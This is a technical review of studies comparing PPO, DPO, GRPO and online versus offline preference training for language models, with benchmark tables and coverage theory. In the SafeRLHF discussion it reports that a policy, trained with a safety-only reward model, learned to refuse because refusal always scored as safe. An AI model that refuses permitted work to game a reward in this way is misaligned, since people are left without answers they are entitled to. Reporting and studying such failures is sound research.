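Xu and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on Llama and Code Llama models from 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. One dataset, SafeRLHF, has more than 30,000 pairs of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Scoring models not used in training rated the results. In the table, helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset. "Alpaca" is Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset, and "Alpaca + safe" is that model further fine-tuned on SafeRLHF's safe answers.

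| Training | Starting model | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | Alpaca + safe | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, no pairs with two unsafe answers | Alpaca + safe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | Alpaca + safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | Alpaca + safe | 99.9% | −2.96 |
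| PPO | Alpaca | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Alpaca + safe | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO's 55.4 per cent, against 99.5 per cent for PPO, comes from its worst configuration. The Alpaca model it started from had not been trained on answers like those in SafeRLHF, and further fine-tuning on such answers raised DPO's result by 16 points. PPO reached 99.5 per cent from the same model without the extra fine-tuning, which is good evidence that it works better than DPO when the stored answers are unlike the policy's own.

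In iterated DPO, the policy wrote new answers in each round and a learned reward model labelled them. The safety rate reached 99.7 per cent by the second round. Fresh samples were thus enough to make DPO safe, but its answers remained much less helpful than PPO's.

PPO depends on the dataset too. When the researchers removed the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, its safety rate fell to 92.6 per cent and its helpfulness rose to 5.88. When they also removed the pairs in which both answers were safe, helpfulness fell to −8.04. The reward model had learned only about safety, so it did not penalise the many refusals the policy sampled, and the policy learned to refuse because refusing was always safe.

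On HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset with 170,000 comparisons, the average score from an outside reward model was 0.532 for the fine-tuned model, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterated DPO and 0.718 for PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties, but PPO's lead on so few prompts could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also repeated the training on only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. DPO's score fell to 0.544, barely above the starting model, and PPO's fell to 0.602. PPO lost more points but kept more of its gain over the starting model, which is consistent with the online view. Sampling did not make up for the missing comparisons, because the reward model learned from the same subset.

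### Experiments on code

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the difference was even greater. Each 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten of those that passed the public tests. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2 per cent of the problems, the PPO model solved 22.4 per cent and the DPO model solved none. The DPO model mostly wrote meaningless fragments of code.

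PPO had a large advantage here besides sampling, because its reward came from running the policy's own programs against test cases, whereas DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The comparison therefore changes the loss, the source of the programs and the source of the feedback at once. Iterated DPO comes closer to a fair test, but it scored 3.2 per cent, still far below the model it started from.

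On APPS, another programming benchmark, the tests also supplied the labels for iterated DPO. This method used the base model's own programs, and used a stored solution when none of them worked. The scores are for introductory problems, with five attempts at each.

| Model size | Fine-tuned only | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
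| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterated DPO lowered the score at every size, even with nearly perfect labels. PPO didn't improve the smallest model's score either. With the 13-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues also tried using the pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned one as the starting point and reference. DPO's average score across difficulty levels fell from 12.8 to 0.24 per cent, while PPO's fell from 15.1 to 13.8 per cent.

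DPO could probably have done better. Xu and colleagues tuned its batch size and tried several values of β, but they report only one learning rate. On code, they trained DPO for only one epoch, because it was already making the model worse, and trained PPO for 16. A score of zero suggests that the run had broken down, and other settings might have prevented that.

### How fragile PPO was

PPO also broke down until Xu and colleagues changed its set-up. They added three techniques one after another to an ordinary implementation, with these results for the 34-billion-parameter code model:

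| Set-up | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Baseline PPO cut the model's score on introductory problems by more than half. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which matters when a program earns 10 points for passing every test and nothing otherwise. Larger batches average out more of the noise in the policy gradient. The moving reference is an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters. It slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy near its starting point on hard tasks.

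Xu and colleagues say that increasing the batch size helped most. In this table, though, normalisation adds more than larger batches in every column, including 20 points against 4 on introductory problems. These gains may depend on the order in which they added the techniques, since they added each one on top of the previous ones.

These results also give considerable support to the case for offline methods. A team that ran standard PPO on APPS would have concluded that reinforcement learning ruins a code model, and would have had reason to agree with Rafailov and colleagues that RLHF is unstable. On dialogue the baseline was already close to the best set-up (0.706 against 0.718), so PPO's fragility depends on the task. *Humanline* (2025) describes the wider literature in similar terms, saying that online training can reach better performance but needs more compute and is less stable.

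The theorem's guarantee that PPO avoids unlikely answers also depends on a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, but PPO worked best on code when the reference model changed during training.

The penalty may also matter less than the theorem suggests. Without the KL penalty (β = 0), PPO scored 0.705 on HH-RLHF, against 0.611 for DPO at its best setting. On APPS, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 per cent without the penalty and 15.1 with it. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a narrow task where the model must write valid settings for audio equipment. DPO often broke the required format at low β, while GRPO kept to it every time, even at β = 0, because any badly formatted sample earned a reward of −1. In these tests, the advantage of online reinforcement learning seems to come mostly from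 scoring the policy's own answers.

### Comparisons with the same data

PPO and DPO differed in more than one way in the code experiments, so later comparisons with matched data are more informative. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an open instruction-tuned model, with each method on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and used the same prompts for PPO. They tuned both methods in pilot runs and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks in six categories. Before this preference training, the model scored 56.8.

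| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of dataset made a much bigger difference, with scores varying by more than six points under either method.

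PPO's largest average gain was 2.9 points in coding, where it led on every dataset. It led by 2.3 points in safety, but that lead came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. PPO trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to reason step by step on maths problems without being shown how, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

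They repeated the test with Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, where DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with a larger reward model. (One sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead, but its table shows PPO ahead.) When they changed PPO's prompts to include more maths and coding, its average dropped to 58.9 and its reasoning score fell by 20 points. Offline DPO doesn't use a separate set of prompts, so it avoids this problem.

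Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta later found much larger gaps in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave offline DPO and GRPO the same prompts and feedback source. For maths, a program checked the final answer. For general instructions, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO used the best and worst of each group as a pair. The starting model generated all of offline DPO's answers before training, so the stored data matched the initial policy, unlike the SafeRLHF data in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

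| Benchmark | Starting model | Offline DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 38.8 |
| AMC23 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 33.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 27.3 | 53.2 | 75.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 32.0 | 39.4 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of GRPO's improvement on the maths tests and AlpacaEval, and about a quarter of it on Arena-Hard. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. When GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval instead, GRPO's lead was 17 points rather than 22. The AMC23 result is the least certain, with standard errors of 5 to 7 points.

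Online DPO did about as well as GRPO on maths and better on AlpacaEval, so these results support online training in general more than reinforcement learning in particular. They also depend on a feedback source that can easily score new answers. A team with only a fixed set of human comparisons would first have to train a reward model on them, as Ivison and colleagues did. The much smaller gap they found may be closer to what that team should expect.

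*Align2Speak* (2025) found a similar result for speech. It applied GRPO to a 380-million-parameter text-to-speech model and compared it with DPO on the same prompts. The character error rate was 0.56 per cent with GRPO and 0.89 with DPO, and GRPO's output also sounded more like the target speaker. With classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique, the error rates were almost equal at 0.53 and 0.55 per cent, but speaker similarity was still higher with GRPO.

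Model size may also affect which method performs better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared post-training methods under identical conditions at several model sizes. A GRPO variant beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters, but the ranking of the methods changed between 3 and 7 billion. A result at one size is therefore weak evidence about results at another. The experiments by Xu et al., Ivison et al. and Lanchantin et al. all used models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

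## The case that the source of the samples matters more than the loss

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO performed much worse than GRPO, but online DPO roughly matched GRPO using the same loss as offline DPO. Some researchers conclude that the classification loss was not the main problem, and that a developer can close most of the gap by keeping the DPO loss and training on fresh answers from the policy. Xu and colleagues found a counterexample, in which iterated DPO made code models worse, but several other comparisons support the claim. Researchers agree less about why fresh answers help.

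### One loop with different refresh intervals

Online, semi-online, iterated and offline DPO are versions of one training loop. The training program copies the policy's current weights into a generator, which writes several answers to each prompt. A reward model or a checking program scores the answers, and a good and a bad one form a preference pair. The training program then updates the policy $s$ times with the DPO loss before copying the weights again.

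With $s = 1$, every update uses answers from the latest policy, which makes the method online DPO. If the program never copies the weights again, it is offline DPO on the starting model's own answers. Iterated DPO typically trains on a whole dataset of pairs before generating the next one. Lanchantin and colleagues use "semi-online" for shorter intervals, such as 10 or 100 updates.

The refresh interval determines only which pairs the policy trains on. The formula for the update on a given pair stays the same, because online DPO treats the sampled answers as fixed text and its gradient leaves out how the update will change what the policy writes next.

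The developer must also decide whether to refresh the reference policy. Copying the current policy into the reference resets every implicit margin to zero and every error weight to 0.5, but it also weakens the KL penalty. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each round finds the exact optimum, a moving reference multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again in every round. Five rounds then have the same effect as dividing β by five. In the earlier toy case with β = 1, the better answer then has a probability of 99.3 per cent instead of 73.1 per cent.

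### One loss, run online and offline

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Yunhao Tang and others at Google DeepMind, 2024) held the loss fixed and changed the source of the answers. Its T5 models are small by current standards, so the experiment is now useful mainly for its design.

The team first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons, then used it as a stand-in for true human preferences to relabel all the training pairs. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs with the IPO loss. The online runs used the same pairs to train a 770-million-parameter "proxy" preference model, which then labelled fresh pairs from the policy. Both preference models take two answers together as input and predict which is better, instead of scoring each answer separately.

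The experiment covered four datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The golden model compared each trained policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, which had been trained online using the golden model's labels.

The researchers plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting policy. They compared the methods at equal divergence because a policy can often gain quality by moving further from its starting point. For both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence grew, which is over-optimisation. At the same divergence, online training generally had a higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two.

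This result was not guaranteed. In most reinforcement learning, an online learner sees true rewards that an offline learner lacks, but here both methods had the same preference labels, and the proxy model could provide no information beyond what it had learned from them. The tuning also favoured the offline side, because the team tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for it but used one fixed configuration for the online runs.

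However, online training used more compute, since it also had to generate answers and train the proxy. The simulated preferences may have helped online training too, because the proxy and golden models are both T5 models, and a small T5 model may imitate a large one more easily than it can imitate people.

### What the ablations ruled out

One possible explanation is that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the DeepMind team saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 for a run of 4,000 updates, and trained a new policy on them offline. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Although the dataset was fixed in advance, each batch contained the answers the policy would have written at that point in training, so the training was both offline and on-policy.

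The researchers then shuffled the pairs, keeping the same prompts, answers and labels, and most of the online advantage disappeared. Shuffled data did little better than the original offline pairs on most tasks, although on Chatbot Arena it came close to online training. The order of the data therefore mattered as well as its content. A policy trained on shuffled data learns at the start from answers it would almost never write, and near the end from mistakes it no longer makes.

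Another possibility was that the original answers were too poor. The researchers generated new pairs with the final online policy, whose answers were much better, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting policy. They tried other combinations as well:

| Source of the two answers in each pair | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the starting policy's own answers | Baseline |
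| Saved online pairs, shuffled | Little better than the baseline, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Both from the final online policy | Barely better than the starting policy |
| Online policy at update 800 and at update 4,000 | No clear gain from the larger contrast |
| Starting policy and online policy at update 800 | Similar to the baseline, with the better of the two depending on the dataset |

Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy. The loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so raising both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. This helps explain why good answers alone were not enough. A pair of excellent answers can train the policy to favor the slightly better one, but it doesn't directly train the policy to favor either over the mediocre answers it currently writes.

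Olmo 3 is an exception to this rule. It improved after offline DPO on pairs in which a strong outside model wrote one answer and a weak outside model wrote the other. The paired answers differed greatly in quality, and Olmo 3 was far larger than the T5 policies.

The team also tested whether policies that are better at classifying pairs also write better answers. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs correctly by their implicit margins. Online policies ranked near or below 50 per cent correctly, no better than chance, but wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy and win rate showed little correlation. The team suggests that online training never teaches a policy to classify a fixed set of pairs, because the pairs change as the policy improves. The online policies also could not rank pairs of their own answers significantly better than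 chance, so they were probably far from the theoretical optimum.

The proxy preference model was a better classifier, with a training accuracy of about 70 to 90 per cent. Its accuracy on the online policy's answers fell as the policy moved away from the original dataset, which probably explains some of the over-optimisation in the online runs.

Performance stayed about the same when the online data was shuffled only slightly, but dropped once the shuffling was extensive enough. This suggests that answers need to be recent, but not strictly on-policy.

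The importance of order also depended on the loss. The team replaced IPO with Best-of-2, which fine-tunes the policy on only the better answer in each pair. Online training still beat training on the original pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, but shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. Stale data may therefore do harm mostly through the rejected answers. Reducing the probability of an answer the policy already almost never gives doesn't usefully change its output, but the same update can change the probabilities of other answers.

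As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data also narrowed considerably on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and the original offline pairs narrowed much more slowly. The larger policies trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so the comparison between sizes is rough.

### How often the policy needs fresh answers

Lanchantin and colleagues also ran DPO at intermediate refresh intervals. In the maths runs, each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. The table adds the semi-online and online DPO runs to the earlier maths results, as percentages of problems solved:

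| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank the methods, especially because the standard errors come from repeated sampling from a trained model, not from repeated training runs.

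For general instructions, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the trained policies on two benchmarks:

| Method | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
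| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The printed headings in Lanchantin and colleagues' table appear to swap the middle two columns. The format of the error ranges and a second table of the same runs both support the order here. The Arena-Hard scores of 32.0, 39.4 and 59.1 quoted earlier are therefore AlpacaEval scores from GPT-4o. With the corrected figures, offline DPO made about half of GRPO's improvement on Arena-Hard under the GPT-4 judge, not a quarter.)

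Online DPO scored higher than GRPO in three of the four columns. Semi-online DPO came close to online DPO in most columns, but with an interval of 10 updates it was seven points behind on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. An interval of 100 was too unstable to use. These runs had 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates covered every prompt about three times. In the maths runs, 100 updates used 6,400 of more than 250,000 problems. An interval that works on a large set of prompts may therefore be too long for a small one.

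In the maths comparison, the online and semi-online DPO runs refreshed the reference policy along with the generator, while the offline run kept it fixed, so some of the gain could come from the weaker KL penalty. The weaker penalty can't explain the instruction results, where every DPO run kept the same reference and the gap between online and offline training was larger.

In further maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues changed the loss while still refreshing the answers. They compared every correct answer with every incorrect one, combined this loss with GRPO's, and added a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen answer. None of these changes made a substantial difference. This is perhaps the best direct evidence that the exact loss matters little once the answers are fresh, at least for maths with a reliable checker.

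Training on fresh answers could still be unstable. Online DPO on maths could collapse into very short answers when the reference model stayed fixed. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, and unstable runs exaggerated this pattern until their reward fell. DPO runs also diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced these failures by raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that limits how much it scales up very small gradients.

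Freshly sampled answers also cannot make up for feedback that doesn't cover a skill. Online DPO on general instructions alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on instructions and maths together raised it to 57.3.

### What coverage theory says

Coverage theory concerns whether the training data contain enough information about the answers that the policy will give. Song and colleagues prove guarantees that require coverage of every possible policy for offline DPO, but only of policies near the reference for online RLHF.

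How far a policy falls short of the optimal policy depends on reward errors on both policies' answers, but the training data limit the average error only on answers from the reference. If a policy writes some answer 1,000 times as often as the reference does, an error on that answer counts 1,000 times as much toward the policy's average error as toward the reference's. The KL penalty keeps RLHF away from the most extreme ratios, whereas DPO has no such protection outside its data.

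The weaker condition can still be hard to meet. Song and colleagues note that the average divergence can be small even when the policy is far more likely than the reference to give a particular answer. With a divergence of one nat, for example, a policy could give an answer a probability of 10 per cent when the reference gives it less than one in 100,000.

HyPO, Song and colleagues' hybrid of offline DPO and a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled answers, also did better than DPO when both were used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ordinary DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. Song and colleagues left methods that also label fresh answers, such as online DPO, to later work.

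Kim and colleagues analyse that case. Their main idea is that coverage changes during training. Each update moves the policy closer to the target, so its next answers are more informative about the target and the next update can be more accurate.

The proof applies to policies that score each answer by a weighted sum of features. Data cover a feature well if the sampled answers vary in it. If every answer is equally polite, for example, comparing them doesn't show how much people value politeness. The coverage constant $C$ is the smallest number such that, for every combination of features, the target policy's answers vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampled answers.

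Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's feature weights and the target's after $k$ rounds, and let $n$ be the number of fresh pairs per round. Apart from constants and logarithms, Kim and colleagues' bound is

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

$C(r)$ is the worst coverage constant for any policy within distance $r$ of the target. It can be as large as $e^{2r}$, and it falls to 1 as $r$ shrinks. The table uses the formula with $C(r) = e^{2r}$, an initial distance of 5 and 2,000 pairs per round. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from experiments on a language model.

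| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 22,026 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 763 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 3.4 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 1.09 | 0.023 |

An offline learner with the same 8,000 pairs would have to draw them all from the starting policy, where the constant is 22,026. Its final distance would be 1.66, and it would need about 40 million pairs to reach 0.023. However, with only 500 pairs per round, the online bound after the first round is 6.64, worse than the starting distance. So online training still needs a starting policy that produces useful answers often enough to learn from.

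The proof assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the labels reflect those preferences, that the policy class contains the target and that each round finds the exact optimum. If the labels come from a flawed reward model, the policy converges to the optimum for that reward model instead. The offline lower bound describes a worst case, so many real datasets will be easier.

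Experiments with language models show a smaller advantage for on-policy samples. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to label two answers to each prompt. Before training, Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 32.0 per cent. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 per cent, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3 per cent. The offline policy scored slightly higher on two of the six other benchmarks, ARC and TruthfulQA, and the two policies had close scores on the other four. In results averaged over five runs on Reddit summaries, on-policy DPO kept improving while offline DPO got worse after its first pass.

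They also found that moving the reference slightly hurt performance. REBEL, which measures each round's change from the previous policy, peaked at 43.8 per cent in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, while a version that corrected for the repeated reward kept improving, to 44.1. They advise against using the previous policy as the reference in on-policy DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues had to update the reference to avoid collapse in their maths runs, so the best choice may depend on the task. Concentrating on the highest-reward answer is less harmful when the reward is whether an answer is correct.

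Kang gives a more favourable theory of offline training by setting an easier goal. If a developer needs only the best answer to each prompt, and that answer beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin, the expected loss from offline training falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Learning the right probability for every answer takes many more comparisons. Assuming such a margin is demanding for text, since changing one word in the best answer often produces another that is nearly as good.

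### Does coverage explain the shuffled data?

Kim and colleagues' theory explains why a policy trained on online answers should learn more than a policy trained only on the starting policy's answers, but not why shuffling the online answers should matter. If training finds the exact optimum for a set of pairs, their order has no effect. A shuffled dataset also keeps the informative answers from late in training. If it mixes five equal rounds, a fifth of its pairs come from the last round, so its coverage constant is at most five times that of the last round alone. Under the theory, shuffled data should therefore work fairly well, but with the IPO loss it mostly did not.

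The result of offline training on the final policy's answers is even harder to explain with this theory. Those answers should be close to the target's and so cover it well. In Kim and colleagues' model, comparing two good answers also helps the policy judge bad ones, because all answers share the same feature weights. The 770-million-parameter policies apparently did not generalise that way. Song and colleagues' condition fits this result better, because it requires the data to cover every policy, and the final policy's answers do not cover those that the starting policy is likely to write.

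Optimisation may explain the other exceptions. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps through a neural network, and earlier steps affect what later ones do. A small network may also be unable to fit old and new answers at once. This would explain why shuffled data worked better with larger policies, and why order mattered less when the loss ignored rejected answers. Coverage may therefore account for more of the online advantage in current models than it did in the DeepMind team's small ones, but none of these studies repeated the shuffling test on a current model.

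### How the samples change the weights

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared how different training methods change a model's weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems, using answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the offline methods. All methods used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The researchers treated each method's total change as a direction in weight space and measured the angle between pairs of directions. The cosine of that angle is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are orthogonal, or at right angles.

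| Method | Source of the answers | Cosine with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | Teacher model | 0.98 |
| Offline GRPO | Teacher model | About 0.74 |
| DPO | Teacher model | About 0.06 |
| Online GRPO | Current policy | 0.025 |

Nikolich and colleagues removed the part of each method's change that pointed in the direction of supervised fine-tuning. This left 67 per cent of the length of offline GRPO's change and 99.8 per cent of online GRPO's. They conclude that much of the similarity between offline methods comes from training on the same fixed answers, and that on-policy sampling disrupts it.

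The two GRPO runs differ in more than the freshness of their samples. The offline answers came from a stronger model, while the online answers came from the policy itself. The offline version also adds 0.1 to every advantage. When all four answers to a problem are correct, their ordinary advantages are zero, so adding the constant makes the update a scaled-down version of supervised fine-tuning. Some of offline GRPO's similarity to fine-tuning therefore comes from its loss.

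DPO's result also shows that a method can move away from the fine-tuning direction without fresh samples. The loss may be responsible, because both answers in each pair have the teacher's style, and subtracting one score vector from the other cancels much of what they share. But DPO also used a tenth of the learning rate of the other offline methods, and about 1,800 pairs where they used 75,000 answers. Changing the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning tenfold was enough to lower the cosine between two runs to about 0.55.

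Near-orthogonality is weak evidence that two methods learn in different ways, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are usually almost orthogonal. Nikolich and colleagues found a cosine of 0.07 between two supervised fine-tuning runs with different random seeds at the lowest learning rate, although the models behaved alike. All the methods in the table shared one seed, which makes their differences more meaningful. But online GRPO was also nearly orthogonal to DAPO, another online method with a similar loss, so online sampling did not lead to one common direction.

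The accuracy results are also hard to attribute to sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model scored 94.0 per cent, DPO 94.2 and online GRPO 93.7, while supervised fine-tuning and offline GRPO fell to about 87. DPO and online GRPO changed the weights about a tenth as much as supervised fine-tuning did, so they may have preserved the model's accuracy by changing it less. Nikolich and colleagues leave a comparison with DPO at a matched learning rate to future work.

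## Whether weighting by classification error helps or misleads

The source of the answers determines which pairs the policy trains on, and the error weight $\sigma(-m)$ determines how strongly it trains on each. The weight concentrates training on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and eases off once the ranking is right. But a policy can disagree with a label either because the pair is hard or because the label is wrong, and the weight treats both cases alike because it depends only on the margin $m$.

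### A wrong label under the error weight

When a policy favours the better of two answers by an implicit margin of 2, the pair has a weight of 0.119 if the label is correct. If the labeler clicked the wrong answer, the same pair has $m = -2$ and a weight of 0.881, so one flipped label cancels about seven correct ones.

The table shows what this does to a large group of similar pairs, 10 per cent of which have flipped labels. It assumes that people would otherwise agree on the better answer and that the policy has the same margin on every pair.

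| Margin in favour of the better answer | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label | Flipped pairs' share of the total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 45% |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 69% |

When 10 per cent of labels are flipped, the margin m stops growing at 2.2, where σ(m) is 0.9. The policy's implicit reward then gives the better response a 90 per cent chance of being labelled as preferred, which matches the share of correct labels. So flipped labels make the policy less confident without reversing its ranking. However, a large model that makes several passes over the data can memorise individual pairs. It then learns each flipped label as an exception, and the high weight on misclassified pairs speeds this up.

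In online training with two samples, the coefficient is half the difference between the reward gap and the margin, so a given error in the reward changes the coefficient by the same amount at every margin. Suppose the true gap is 2 and a faulty scorer reverses its sign at random in 10 per cent of cases. At a margin of 2, a correct score gives a coefficient of 0 and a reversed one gives −2, which is larger in magnitude than any single label can produce under DPO. But the average gap is still 1.6, and the margin settles there. With Bradley-Terry labels for the same gap and 10 per cent of them flipped, DPO settles at 1.4, so random noise lowers the margin by about the same amount in both methods.

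RLHF also weights examples by classification error, because its reward model minimises the same logistic loss. If the reward model scores the better answer higher by 2, a flipped label also gets a weight of 0.881.

### Saturation and the case for IPO

When each pair has one fixed label, the weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this makes the KL penalty ineffective. If one answer always wins, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever β is.

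"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the problem to a general objective that rewards a policy for some function of its probability of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. When Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to the log-odds function. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a win probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent is rewarded as much as raising it from 50 to 91 per cent. IPO uses the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. For two answers that the reference finds equally likely, one of which always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. This probability is 0.62 when β = 1 and 0.51 when β = 10, while DPO's optimum is 1 in both cases.

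Small samples make unanimous results common. If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer, three labelers will all choose it 51 per cent of the time, and with only one labeler every result is unanimous. In principle RLHF has the same fault. Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores from reaching the infinite values that the data imply. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection.

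Azar and colleagues' experiments show the effect in an extreme form. They trained a policy over three answers on three comparisons, in which the first answer beat both others and the second beat the third. DPO gave the first answer almost all the probability at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when β was large. Each run made 18,000 updates on batches of nine, so it used each comparison about 54,000 times, whereas a typical DPO run uses each pair only a few times. The margin grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 3 to 10 takes about 1,100 times as many updates as reaching 3. Few runs will get near the infinite margin, and Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping also limits overfitting. But with β = 0.1, a margin of 3 already means a log-ratio difference of 30 nats, so the policy can drift far from the reference before the weight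 becomes small.

(A second experiment is meant to show that DPO excludes answers that never win. The printed dataset has one answer beating another and then losing to it, and it omits the third answer altogether. DPO would start at its minimum on that dataset and have no reason to exclude anything, so this is probably a misprint.)

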